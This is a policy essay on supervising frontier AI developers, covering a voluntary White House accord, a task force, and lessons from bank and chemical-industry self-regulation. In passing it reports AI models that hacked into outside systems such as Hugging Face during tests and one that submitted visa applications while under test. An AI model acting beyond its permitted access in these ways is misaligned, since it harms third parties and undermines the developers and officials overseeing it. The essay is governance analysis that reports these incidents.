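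The public therefore first heard about the incident from the victim. OpenAI's security staff had also noticed the activity, but the statement does not give the date. The Safety and Security Committee of OpenAI's board oversaw the review. The statement lists the outsiders OpenAI had told or brought in: Hugging Face, a software supplier, the owners of other services the models had used, the security firm CrowdStrike, and the research organisations METR and Redwood Research. The list includes no government body. OpenAI may have told officials privately, and California's law may have required it to tell the state, but there is no public evidence that either institute heard before the general public.

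The Hugging Face case prompted Anthropic to review its own past tests. *Make AI Companies Criminally Liable for Preventable Harm* (Slabe, 2026) recounts that Anthropic disclosed three intrusions on 30 July that it had missed at the time, and that Meta made a similar disclosure in early August. It is unclear whether officials learned of these cases early either. By September Anthropic had reported a fourth intrusion. The UK institute disclosed the accident in its own cyber tests during the same weeks.

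Testing before release would probably not have prevented the Hugging Face incident, which happened inside OpenAI during a test that its own staff had designed. The prototype was for research only and OpenAI never intended to release it, whereas the American agreements, as NIST has described them, concern models before and after release.

On 29 September the New York Times reported that OpenAI executives had brushed aside internal safety warnings months before the hacking began, according to Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*. If the report is right, something like the invented story of Larkfield's security staff happened at a real company. To find out why the executives brushed the warnings aside, an official would have needed to interview them and the people who gave the warnings.

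### Four layers and six signatures

The same day, President Trump and six technology executives signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, had come up with the idea about a week earlier while talking to House Speaker Mike Johnson at a state dinner. Zuckerberg circulated a draft and Jensen Huang of Nvidia gathered support for it, according to press reports summarised in *‘This is a start’: Zuckerberg drafted the Trump AI accord* (Stan, 2026). Administration officials helped shape the text before the executives agreed to it at a lunch.

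The text fills one page. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes the four layers of control that it sets out for any company training and deploying frontier models:

1. Internal controls. The company monitors what its models can do and whether they behave as intended, during training as well as deployment. The controls cover cybersecurity, biological and chemical risks, and the company should make sure that its models don't hack or enter other systems in unintended ways.
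2. An internal checking team. This team confirms that the controls, monitoring and detection work, and that the company fixes the problems they reveal.
3. An independent external auditor or evaluator, who assesses whether the controls are working.
4. An independent committee of the board. It oversees the people who run the controls, receives their reports and those of the internal and external auditors, and ensures that the company puts problems right.

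Banks have long used much the same arrangement, in which one group manages a risk, another checks that work, and auditors report to the board. Under the Accord, each developer would therefore have many of the things a bank examiner looks at first.

The signatories were Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Sundar Pichai of Google, Zuckerberg, Huang, OpenAI's president Greg Brockman, and Elon Musk for xAI, which is now part of SpaceX. Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard (2026) noted in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* that the companies were already taking some of the steps in some form, or had promised to.

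Of the five developers with testing agreements with the US institute, only Microsoft did not sign the Accord. Its chief executive, Satya Nadella, was at the lunch, as was Jeff Bezos of Amazon, which also did not sign. Meta and Nvidia signed, although the institute has not announced an agreement with either. Two weeks later Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, called on companies and governments to create "real and effective safety standards" (AFP's *Microsoft's Brad Smith calls for 'real and effective' AI safety standards* (2026)). That may have been a criticism of the Accord, but it does not explain why Microsoft did not sign.

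Trump told reporters that the Accord was "morally binding" and that he was seeing "tremendous self-policing". *Trump says AI firms will self-police, so employers should too* (Human Resources Director, 2026) pointed out that the Accord has no legal force and names no auditors. The vice president used the occasion to praise the administration's preference for working with AI companies instead of regulating them, according to *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord* (Robles, 2026).

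### The Super Intelligence Force

Trump had promised to put someone in charge of the agreement, and on 4 October he announced the Super Intelligence Force (Ruberry, 2026, *Trump unveils AI task force*). Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, chairs it. Andrew Ferguson, the chairman of the FTC, which was already investigating two of the signatories, is one of his deputies. The vice president, the defense and Treasury secretaries and David Sacks are also members. The Force has 120 days to report on the risks and opportunities of AI and on what the federal government should be responsible for.

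Before its first official meeting, the Force warned AI companies to report any rogue behaviour by their models and correct it immediately. An Anthropic model had prompted the warning by submitting visa applications while under test, according to a State Department spokesman cited in *Trump AI directive sparks questions* (Gold, 2026). The Force's leaders wrote that they would not tolerate "delayed notification, inadequate corrective action, and a failure to take responsibility". The wording suggests that they thought Anthropic had been slow to tell them.

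The warning went further than anything either institute has said publicly to a developer. It concerned what a company does after something goes wrong, and whether its leaders admit it. But the Force did not say how soon a company had to report or what would happen if it reported late.

The Force met on 15 October and adopted its charter, which started the 120-day period, according to *White House's AI task force gets to work* (Gold, 2026). The period ends on 12 February 2027. The members also agreed to commission a study from the president's council of science advisers on cybersecurity and critical infrastructure, biosecurity, and "model control and accountability". They did not discuss new laws or rules, according to the White House's account of the meeting.

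Two projects that came out of the meeting matter for supervision. Clayton and Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, run a working group on the Accord. Emil Michael, an under secretary at the defense department and another of Clayton's deputies, is to build a system for developers to warn the government early about breaches, hacks, jailbreaks and other problems (Stan (2026), in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*). The institute's role in either project is unclear, though its senior officials were due to start reporting to Cairncross and to the president's science adviser.

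A reporting system would fill a gap, since in July an outsider had to wait for Hugging Face to notice that someone had broken in. Its designers will have to decide what happens to a company that reports promptly. American pilots are more willing to report their own mistakes because their confidential reports go to NASA rather than to the aviation regulator, which can suspend their licences. Michael's system will serve a task force whose leaders include the head of a law enforcement agency, so a developer's lawyers will want to know whether a report could be used as evidence.

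### The deadlines of 3 December

The Accord had no timetable when the companies signed it. On 3 December, members of the Force met representatives of all six companies, and the White House then published the dates below, which Stan (2026) lists in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*.

| What each company has promised | Deadline |
|---|---|
| Set up its own team to keep watch on the safety of its models | 31 December 2026 |
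| Engage an outside auditor | 31 December 2026 |
| Announce how and when it will put its technical safety controls in place | 31 December 2026 |
| Adopt minimum internal standards for those controls | 31 January 2027 |
| Try to have independent directors meet as a committee and check whether the company is keeping to the Accord | 31 January 2027 |

The companies are supposed to hire auditors a month before they must have standards for the auditors to check. This could be useful if the auditors comment on the standards while the companies are still writing them. But the standards are internal, and nothing in the announcement prevents a company from setting them at a level it already meets. Stan also notes that the auditors have no deadline. A board committee could therefore find on 31 January, before the auditor has reported anything, that the company has complied with the Accord.

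The promise about the board is also the weakest. *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, a Reuters story in the Jerusalem Post, quotes the White House as saying that each company "will aim to" have the committee meet by the end of January, so a company that misses that date would not have broken its promise.

### The auditor's position

On paper, the Accord does better than the institutes' agreements on several parts of the seven-part test for continuing supervision. It involves the board, and its controls apply during training, so they don't depend on a release. The auditor's reports to the board committee would resemble a supervisor's written findings, and the internal checking team and the committee are both responsible for making sure the company acts on them. No published agreement with either institute contains anything similar.

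However, the test is about what a supervisor can do, and under the Accord the company does nearly all of this itself. It chooses and hires the auditor, and presumably pays the bill. Companies also pay their financial auditors, and Congress addressed the resulting conflict of interest in 2002, after Enron collapsed. It made the board's audit committee responsible for hiring the auditor at listed companies, and created a body to inspect audit firms. The Accord has no equivalent of either. A company could let the executives whose controls are being audited choose the auditor, and could replace the auditor the next year if it disliked the result.

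There are also few outside auditors to hire. The investigation of the Hugging Face incident shows what a good one can do. METR and Redwood Research published their own findings, including that about 700 AI agents had taken part in the attack, but OpenAI had invited them in. METR also tests Anthropic's models, and if it audited several of the signatories, it would come to depend on them for much of its work. Common audit standards would make it easier for new firms to enter the business. *Prominent tech CEOs sign voluntary White House AI safety accord* (Deutscher, 2026) reports that a startup called AIUC released a set in 2025 with help from several prominent AI companies.

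The auditor's report goes to the board committee, and no one in government has a right to see it. Clayton's working group could ask for a copy, and a company that wanted to stay on good terms with the administration might well send one, though it could send a summary instead. An AI developer does not have to disclose a bad audit to anyone outside the company, whereas a nuclear plant's insurer and the other utilities learn of a bad grade from INPO.

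The Accord sets no penalty for missing a date. The most likely consequence is embarrassment, and outsiders will be able to see at least some of the failures, because the dates are public and it is easy to tell whether a company has an auditor on 31 December. That is an improvement on the UK institute's early access, which ministers are reluctant to discuss. Ferguson's agency might have a case against a company that told customers about an independent audit that never took place. The administration could also hurt a developer by other means, as it did with export controls in June, or ignore a missed deadline by a company it likes.

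The remaining parts of the test are whether the examination recurs regularly and whether the arrangement will last. The companies have promised one round of steps but have not committed to annual audits. Signatories are free to leave, and the task force that set the dates may have finished its work by mid-February.

### Structure without culture

All four layers concern who checks whom and who receives which report. They do not cover pay, promotion, how managers treat bad news, or what happens to an employee who delivers it. Four of the six signatories had already accepted terms on all of these in the safety chapter of the European code of practice.

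OpenAI's experience shows why the omission matters. The company already had much of the structure the Accord recommends, including a board safety committee and an internal advisory group under its framework for managing serious risks. If executives did dismiss the warnings, either the committee never heard about them or it heard and did not act, and it is unclear from the published account which happened. An auditor checking whether a control works may also never learn that an engineer has stopped asking for a better one.

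A defender of the Accord could reply that structure has to come first, because staff need someone to take a warning to. Larkfield's security staff could appeal only to the head of product. Under the Accord, they would also have had a checking team that reported to directors and whose job was to notice that nobody was monitoring the model. The head of product could still have overruled the staff about the release date, but he would have found it harder to reduce the matter to one reassuring line in a board paper. His bonus would still have depended on the release date, though, and the staff's colleague would still have missed her promotion.

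### A start, or a substitute

The Hitavada's *Tech giants vow to safeguard ‘super intelligence’* (2026) quotes Zuckerberg describing the Accord as "a start and an accord that the whole industry could come to". Amodei, who wants development to slow down, also called it a start. The text leaves room for legislation: "Over time, it may make sense to codify these steps into laws and regulations." Lawmakers who did so would begin with terms that six companies had already accepted in public, much as Britain's Parliament did with bank supervision in 1979.

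Other facts support this view. Meta, which had refused to sign the European code, accepted a board committee and an outside auditor. The Accord had no dates in September and five by December, so officials can evidently get more from a voluntary pledge by going back to the companies. OpenAI halted the rollout of a new model over safety concerns the day before the signing, though no official had ordered it to. Shri Narayanan, an engineering professor at the University of Southern California, thought the Accord balanced regulation with the freedom that innovation needs, including innovation in safety.

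Critics think the Accord will replace the law it mentions. Sacks said after the signing that the companies were "accepting responsibility" for safety, which sounds more like the end of a policy than its beginning, and Trump promised the same day not to restrict the technology. Robin Jia, a computer scientist at the same university as Narayanan, doubted that anyone should put "so much faith in self-policing" after the summer's hacking incidents. Alex Pascal of the Berkman Klein Center, which studies the internet and society, argued that only legal liability, regulation and a change in the competition between developers would reduce the danger. His point about competition is the hardest for the Accord's supporters to answer. A signatory that delays a model because of a bad audit may lose customers to Microsoft or Amazon, which have promised nothing, just as Britain's recognised banks lost business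 to fringe banks.

The signatories have also agreed to meet regularly to set standards, which could eventually produce some of the peer pressure that INPO relies on. Competition law complicates such meetings. The Associated Press's *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown* (2026) reports that chatbot subscribers sued the four companies on 18 September, alleging that their leaders' public support for slowing down was an illegal agreement among competitors. Amodei had asked the government for a narrow antitrust waiver for safety talks, while OpenAI's Sam Altman had said that safety work did not need to wait for one.

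The critics are right that the Accord is currently a form of self-regulation, largely written by its members, in which the government only sets dates and observes. But their strongest objections are to what the Accord lacks, and a later government could add the missing parts while keeping the rest. Turning the existing text into law, as the companies suggested, would not be enough. A statute that only copied the four layers would require every developer to hire an auditor and form a committee, but it would give officials no right to read what the auditor wrote.

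## How far goodwill could carry supervision of governance and culture

Under the Accord, a government that wants to examine a company's governance still has to ask for the company's consent. Philadelphia Electric and the British banks allowed outsiders to ask searching questions, then largely decided for themselves how to act on the answers. Researchers have long studied when companies act on official persuasion, mostly in fields such as tax and pollution. Their work gives some idea of how much an AI developer would do to please an institute.

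### Persuasion with penalties in reserve

The best-known theory is in *Responsive Regulation* (1992), by the American lawyer and economist Ian Ayres and the Australian criminologist John Braithwaite. They argue that officials should start with persuasion and get tougher only if a firm does not respond. Their pyramid of options has advice and discussion at the base, where most cases should end, followed by warning letters, civil penalties, prosecution and, at the top, loss of a licence. *Consequences of Tit‐for‐Tat Enforcement* calls this arguably the most influential model of enforcement in recent years.

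The theory assumes that managers want profits but also want to obey the law and think of themselves as responsible. An official who opens with a threat loses the goodwill of those who would have cooperated anyway, but one who can only persuade will fail when a lot of money is at stake. Officials with penalties in reserve can be friendly without losing their influence. Braithwaite (2007), in *Responsive Regulation and Taxation*, says that taxpayers who know about the penalties will generally comply after persuasion and education, so a legitimate tax authority seldom needs to impose penalties.

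The moderate sanctions in the middle of the pyramid matter as much as the severe ones at the top. Ayres and Braithwaite warn that an agency whose only sanction is drastic can hardly ever use it, and that firms know this. The American government could hardly impose export controls like those it used against Anthropic on a company whose board papers were too short. The court power in Anthropic's draft bill would have been no more useful in such a case.

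Ayres and Braithwaite also propose "enforced self-regulation", in which a company writes its own rules, the regulator approves them, and breaking them becomes an offence. California's law is similar, except that no official has to approve a developer's framework first.

Some later evidence supports the theory. On his web page *Responsive regulation*, Braithwaite cites a 2016 review of research on corporate crime by Natalie Schell-Busey and three colleagues. They found that single measures, such as a new law or a punishment, had weak or uncertain effects, and that combinations of measures did better. But Braithwaite himself accepts in *Limits on Violence; Limits on Responsive Regulatory Theory* (2014) that a tough peak does not always encourage cooperation, because violence there can be counterproductive. Even without violence, a government that shuts down an AI company's products during a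 quarrel may find the company less willing to talk.

### Responsible Care and the plants that policed themselves

In 1984 an accident at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people and damaged the reputation of the whole chemical industry. Five years later the industry's main American trade association launched a programme called Responsible Care, which every member had to adopt. Its six codes contained more than 100 management practices, but firms set their own targets and assessed their own progress. One of the association's board members described the approach as a "velvet glove, but no iron fist", and in the programme's first decade the association expelled nobody for falling short.

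King and Lenox, in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000), tested whether the programme reduced pollution. American law required chemical plants to report their toxic emissions, so the researchers had figures for 3,606 plants and about 1,500 firms from 1987 to 1996. Only 130 of the firms took part in 1990, and 160 by 1996, but they were large and owned about a third of the plants. King and Lenox weighted 246 chemicals by toxicity and compared each plant's emissions with the amount expected for its size and line of business.

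Participating firms started out dirtier than similar firms, and from 1990 they improved more slowly, by about 0.045 standard deviations a year on the measure that adjusted for size and line of business. King and Lenox also compared the years before and after the programme began. The yearly rate at which emissions fell rose by about 11 percentage points among firms outside the programme, but by less than two among participants.

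Taking part in Responsible Care probably did not speed up a firm's improvement, but the evidence is too weak to conclude that it made firms worse. When King and Lenox compared each firm only with its own past, the gap was no longer statistically significant, partly because few firms had joined or left. Participants may also have reported their emissions more carefully, and the industry's total emissions fell by nearly half.

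King and Lenox suspected that Responsible Care worked as a smoke screen. Outsiders found it harder to tell a careless firm from a careful one once the careless firm had joined, and critics may have turned their attention to firms that had stayed out. An AI developer could use a government institute's review in the same way. King and Lenox suggested that self-regulation may need penalties imposed by "informed outsiders", who know enough to judge a firm and have no stake in the outcome. They contrasted Responsible Care with INPO, which had the backing of the NRC.

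In two 2013 papers, Shanti Gamper-Rabindran and Stephen Finger found that Responsible Care plants polluted more than comparable plants but had fewer accidents. An explosion kills a company's own workers and stops production, whereas the neighbours suffer much of the harm from pollution. Voluntary programmes may therefore work best when a failure would also hurt the company. OpenAI's one-day repair of ChatGPT Agent fits this explanation.

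By 2002 the industry had tightened the programme, replacing the old codes and adding a security programme that third parties would verify, according to Duke Chronicle's *Fuqua study finds pollution problems* (2002). King later wrote in Tuck School of Business' *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?* that effective programmes rely on pressure from campaign groups or the threat of regulation, and on clear and impartial checks.

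Short and Toffel (2010), in *Making Self-Regulation More Than Merely Symbolic*, asked when companies keep a promise to police themselves. They studied American industrial plants covered by the Clean Air Act between 1993 and 2003. Some had reported their own violations to the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) and promised to prevent more, under a policy that offered lower penalties in return. Plants were more likely to keep the promise if inspectors were watching them and their competitors closely. Plants that had volunteered without an explicit threat of punishment were also more likely to keep it. Those with a bad record were significantly less likely to follow through.

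These findings support Ayres and Braithwaite on the value of official monitoring, but suggest that threatening a firm too early can undermine its voluntary commitment. A government that wanted to review developers' culture would do better to invite them before a scandal than after one. It should also expect the least from the companies that most need to change. The inspectors at these plants had a legal right of entry, so Short and Toffel were studying goodwill in firms already under compulsory supervision. They concluded that self-regulation can be useful but cannot replace traditional enforcement.

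### What a relationship is worth

A simple calculation with invented figures illustrates how much a company might spend to keep an institute's goodwill. Suppose the institute asks the company to remedy a finding at a cost of *c*, and refusing would end the relationship. The relationship is worth *b* a year to the company in free expert testing, early warning of threats, and a good name with customers and ministers. The company values a dollar next year at *d* dollars today, where *d* is between 0 and 1, and a dollar the year after at *d*². Keeping the relationship is then worth *bd* + *bd*² + *bd*³ + …, or *bd*/(1 − *d*). The company remedies the finding if *c* is no more than that.

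If *b* is $10 million and *d* is 0.9, the limit is $90 million. The company will pay $20 million for a system that monitors its internal use of models, but will refuse to delay a release if the delay would cost $300 million.

Suppose the relationship has only a 50% chance of surviving each year, perhaps because the government keeps replacing the institute's director. The weight on next year halves to 0.45, and the limit falls to about $8 million, so the company will no longer pay even for the monitoring. Doubling the relationship's yearly value would raise the limit only to about $16 million, so an institute in this position needs stability more than new favours to offer.

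A threat of legislation raises the limit. If refusing would add 25 percentage points to the chance of a law that would cost the company $1 billion in today's money, the company has another $250 million at stake. With the original $90 million, that is enough to make it accept the delay. Only the added chance counts, so the threat gives a company no reason to give way if it thinks the law will pass whatever it does or will never pass. British ministers have been promising a bill since 2024, and the promise has probably lost some of its force.

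| Situation | Most the company would spend on a remedy |
|---|---|
| The relationship is worth $10 million a year and the company expects it to last | $90 million |
| The relationship has an even chance of surviving each year | About $8 million |
| The relationship would last, but the institute would end it after only one refusal in four | $22.5 million |
| The relationship would last, and refusing adds 25 percentage points to the chance of a $1 billion law | $340 million |

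The third row may be the most realistic. An institute that breaks with a developer loses its access, so it has good reason to overlook a refusal. The UK institute kept working with Anthropic after the company left it out of the Mythos 5.1 release. That was sensible, because the institute would have known less after a break, but it also suggested to other developers that they could leave the institute out of a release with few consequences.

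The calculation treats a company as a single decision-maker acting only on calculated gains and losses. Many employees want to fix a dangerous fault regardless of the institute's view, and a remedy that saves the company money needs no outside pressure. The people who decide may also have something to lose personally. Changing a bonus scheme costs the company almost nothing but could cost the head of product a great deal, and many findings about governance are similar.

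### A review by consent at Larkfield

Suppose Larkfield, the invented developer, has released its model without incident. A competitor then has a serious accident, and Larkfield's customers start asking how it handles warnings from its own staff. The chair of the board invites the institute to find out. It helps that the invitation comes from her and not from the chief executive, who would be asking the institute to judge his own decisions. Many companies would never send such an invitation, and some would send it mainly for publicity.

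The institute proposes a ten-week review by a team of five: two organisational psychologists, a former bank examiner, and two people who know how developers train and use their models. None of them tests Larkfield's products. Larkfield's lawyers reply with a narrower scope, the "release process", which leaves out pay and any model used only inside the company. The review could easily fail here without anyone noticing, because the institute has no right to insist on more and ministers would like to announce that the review is going ahead. In this story the chair puts both subjects back, on condition that the team does not see individual salaries.

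The reviewers begin with the board paper and its single line on safety. They then ask for the messages that the security staff and the head of product exchanged in the two weeks before the release. Larkfield's lawyers object that sharing the messages could make it harder to keep them out of a future lawsuit. After a month of argument, the reviewers agree to read them at Larkfield's office without making copies. Some of the discussion took place on private phones, and nobody will hand over those messages. *Dedicated continuous supervision of AI companies* points out that banks forbid staff to discuss work on personal email or messaging services so that supervisors can see the record.

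The reviewers themselves choose 40 people from the staff list to interview, and Larkfield agrees in writing that its confidentiality agreements don't apply to the interviews. No manager or lawyer attends. Everyone in the company also receives an anonymous survey. The woman who missed her promotion agrees to talk, then cancels the evening before; the reviewers can keep her name out of the report but can't protect her job.

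They make four findings:

- Nobody monitors what the company's models do when staff use them internally.
- The board does not hear about requests for a delay that managers have refused.
- The manager who decides on those requests has a bonus that depends on the release date.
- Security staff believe that taking a concern to a director will damage their careers.

Larkfield accepts the first two, sets aside $20 million for monitoring, and promises to "consider" the bonus. It disputes the finding about careers and produces a performance review to show that the missed promotion had other causes. The reviewers reply that 58% of security staff in the survey expected to suffer for raising a concern, compared with 21% elsewhere in the company. Larkfield points out that only 35 security staff answered.

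That is a fair objection, and no court or appeal body exists to settle it. The two sides could have agreed at the start on a panel to hear disputes, with members such as a retired judge and a director from another industry. They could also have agreed that the report would go to the independent directors unedited, with Larkfield's objections attached. A chief executive with the right to approve the text would probably remove the finding about careers.

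Six months later the reviewers return. The board now sees a list of refused requests, and monitoring covers most of the company, but not yet the team using the newest model to build its successor. The bonus scheme has not changed. Larkfield plans to release the newest model in three weeks. The reviewers recommend waiting until the monitoring is complete, but waiting would cost $300 million in sales. Larkfield thanks them, releases the model on time, which breaks no promise, and suggests resuming the review "in a calmer period".

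The review would still have been worth doing. Larkfield would know far more about what its models were doing, and neither institute has published as detailed a review of a company. Out of goodwill, Larkfield would have paid for the monitoring and changed the board's papers, but it would not have changed the bonus or the release date.

### Partial substitutes for a statute

With a binding contract, the company would give its consent in advance. In January, before anyone knew what the reviewers would find, Larkfield could have agreed to let them see pay records and report directly to the board. It could also have agreed to give twelve months' notice before leaving, so that it could not withdraw three weeks before a release. The contract could also limit who in government may read the files, which would reassure companies that worry about the White House.

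A contract would be awkward to enforce because the government would struggle to prove how much it had lost by not seeing a board paper. The contract could fix a sum in advance, but a court may refuse to enforce a sum that is out of proportion to the government's interest. The notice period would probably be more useful to the government than the damages. The larger problem is that the company needs a reason to sign.

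Government purchasing could provide one. If staying in the arrangement also protected government business, and this raised the yearly value of the relationship from $10 million to $50 million, the limit in the calculation would rise to $450 million and Larkfield would accept the delay. But the threat works only if ministers are willing to go without the best model, which defence officials in particular may refuse to do. Tying contracts to participation would also give a hostile administration a way to punish a company by failing it on "culture", so the standards would have to be public and the reviewers independent of the officials who buy the models.

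A legal safe harbour is a promise of more lenient treatment for companies that do something useful, such as the EPA's for plants that reported their own violations. It requires legislation or an agency with penalties to reduce, but companies remain free to stay out. Parliament or Congress could, for example, limit the liability of developers that accept a review. King and Lenox identified the danger that a firm could use mere membership as evidence that it had not been negligent. The protection should therefore depend on fixing the problems reviewers find, rather than on inviting the review.

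Publication would be less demanding. King and Lenox could measure the chemical firms' progress only because the law made plants report their emissions, and there are no comparable figures on how AI developers treat internal warnings. An institute and a company could agree to publish the date and scope of each review and the number of findings still open after a year, while keeping the findings themselves confidential. Customers and insurers could then press the company about what was published. Larkfield would dispute each finding harder to keep the number down, but that seems an acceptable drawback.

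Peer pressure alone looks less promising. The chemical industry held thousands of meetings at which leading firms could press laggards to improve, with no visible effect on members' emissions. Part of the difficulty, as Lenox (2004) explains in *The prospects for industry self-regulation of environmental externalities*, is that the whole industry suffers when self-regulation fails, so each firm is tempted to leave the effort to others. A handful of AI developers could watch each other more easily than 160 chemical firms could, but competition law restricts how far an industry can punish its members.

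Braithwaite has suggested another approach, "networked escalation", for countries whose governments are too weak to take on powerful corporations. Their regulators can recruit allies and escalate through them. He had poor countries in mind, but Britain is in a somewhat similar position with American AI developers. If Larkfield's contract allowed it, the UK institute could take any finding Larkfield ignored to the company's insurers, its largest customers or the European AI Office. Larkfield would be reluctant to sign such a clause, which suggests that it would work.

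Without a new law, the most effective measures would probably be a contract with a notice period and a published count of open findings. Neither would be likely to make a company accept a $300 million delay. That would take valuable government business or a believable threat of legislation.

### Candour, skill and distance

Defenders of voluntary access would object that legal powers would end the candour that makes testing useful. They can cite Short and Toffel's finding that companies follow through less when they volunteer under threat. But the same research found that close inspection helped, and Anthropic kept cooperating with the UK institute during the FTC's inquiry. The objection is also much weaker for governance than for technical testing. Developers have been open with the institutes about technical weaknesses, and a clumsy law could end that openness. But no developer is known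 to have shown an institute how its managers treated an unwelcome warning, so there is much less candour about governance to lose.

A government could therefore leave technical testing voluntary and give a separate body the right to ask for documents and interviews about governance. Engineers would have to trust the testers not to pass on everything they heard. One possible rule comes from INPO, which goes to the NRC about a reportable defect only if the utility fails to report it. The arrangement would not be fully reliable, because a tester who heard about a grave danger might not want to wait for the company to act.

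Another objection is that testers are the wrong people to judge culture. The institutes hired them to break models' safeguards, which is poor preparation for telling whether silence in a meeting means agreement or fear. A tester who needs next month's prototype from a team of engineers will also hesitate to write that the team's manager bullies people. The Dutch central bank hired psychologists to fill its skills gap, and an institute could do the same if it kept them separate from its testers.

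Distance is harder to maintain, even for a separate team. *Dedicated continuous supervision of AI companies* quotes a list of remedies that Wills collected from finance and nuclear power:

- moving supervisors to a different company at least every five years;
- making them wait several years before they can work for a company they supervised;
- examining one issue across several companies at once;
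- appointing someone to argue against the team's conclusions.

An institute could adopt most of these measures without a statute. Long waiting periods would deter specialists who expect to move between companies and government, and such specialists are scarce. Examining several companies together has fewer drawbacks and would have helped with the dispute at Larkfield. If 58% of security staff there feared for their careers, compared with about 20% at four other developers, the small sample would matter less.

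Ayres and Braithwaite propose a more radical safeguard against officials growing too close to a firm. They would let a public interest group see the same information as the regulator, join the negotiations and take action itself if the regulator does nothing. AI developers are very unlikely to agree to this voluntarily, and much of what the institutes handle is too dangerous to share widely. A few outsiders with security clearance, such as academics with no industry funding, might be acceptable to both the institutes and the developers.

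Wills thinks government can attract skilled people without matching industry salaries, because it can offer them public service and the power to make important decisions. A voluntary institute can offer only part of this. That has been enough to attract good testers in Britain, but an experienced bank examiner might not enjoy writing findings that a company could ignore.

### Proposals for supervising developers directly

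Several writers would start from legal powers instead. Wills would have supervisors begin gently, by collecting regular reports and spreading good safety practices from one developer to another. Supervisors would use their stronger powers, up to revoking a licence, only if they later found serious risks. This is close to Ayres and Braithwaite's pyramid, and it addresses the complaint that nobody knows enough about AI to write detailed rules, because officials would learn before imposing restrictions.

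*Dedicated continuous supervision of AI companies* also argues that the more predictable a company's reports are, the more easily it can satisfy their form while ignoring their purpose, so supervisors need to be able to make unexpected requests. Supervision this close is expensive, and the essay finds it in full only in finance and nuclear power. But it counts only three to six American companies at the frontier, and they could pay for their own supervision through fees, as financial firms commonly do. The essay acknowledges that politics may explain the close supervision of finance and nuclear power as much as good reasoning does.

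Ball and Ramakrishnan are less committed to a particular set of powers. The lightest option they describe would only require large developers to disclose their riskiest activities and any dangerous new capabilities. The strictest would subject them to licences and constant inspection, like nuclear plants. In between, the law could require a chief risk officer who reports directly to the board, or independent auditors for the most dangerous decisions. They consider some form of disclosure prudent but do not choose among the stricter options, and they say they may disagree with each other about them. They do suggest disclosure at regular intervals, with extra reports before major decisions, so that oversight would no longer be tied to model releases.

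They also argue that the computing power used to train a model, a common basis for deciding which companies to supervise, has become a poor guide to danger. In 2024 OpenAI's o1-mini, a small model probably well below the usual threshold, beat many frontier models at programming. It is also hard to say what counts as training, for instance when one model generates the data for another. A company's yearly spending is easier to measure and changes more slowly.

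A developer could try to stay under a spending threshold by dividing its budget among subsidiaries. Ball and Ramakrishnan answer that courts and regulators already know how to treat related companies as one, and that the split would be obvious with so few firms to watch. If dangerous capabilities spread to many smaller companies, they would still want supervision at the frontier, but they admit that they have no very good answer for the companies behind it.

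These proposals all leave a government agency with wide discretion, and recent American experience is a reason for caution. In 2026 the administration forced out an institute's director after four days, and it could also tell a supervisor which companies to target. One alternative is a self-regulatory organisation, a private body with legal authority over its own industry. The best-known example is FINRA, which oversees American brokers under the SEC's supervision. Lawfare, a publication on law and security, describes a version for AI that the executive branch has been considering. Every frontier developer would have to obey the body's rules, and could appeal its decisions to a government supervisor and then to a federal court.

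Such a body could hire at industry salaries and would be harder for a new administration to redirect. But its members would be the companies it was supposed to discipline, and critics fear that they would capture it. Lawfare argues that carefully designing the body's governance and its relationship with the supervising agency can address this. A company that disliked a finding could appeal but could not leave, which is the difference from the Accord that mattered most for the chemical firms. However, ARI complains that no existing law or current proposal requires a developer's safety practices to be adequate for the risks, and a body that enforced only weak rules would not change that.
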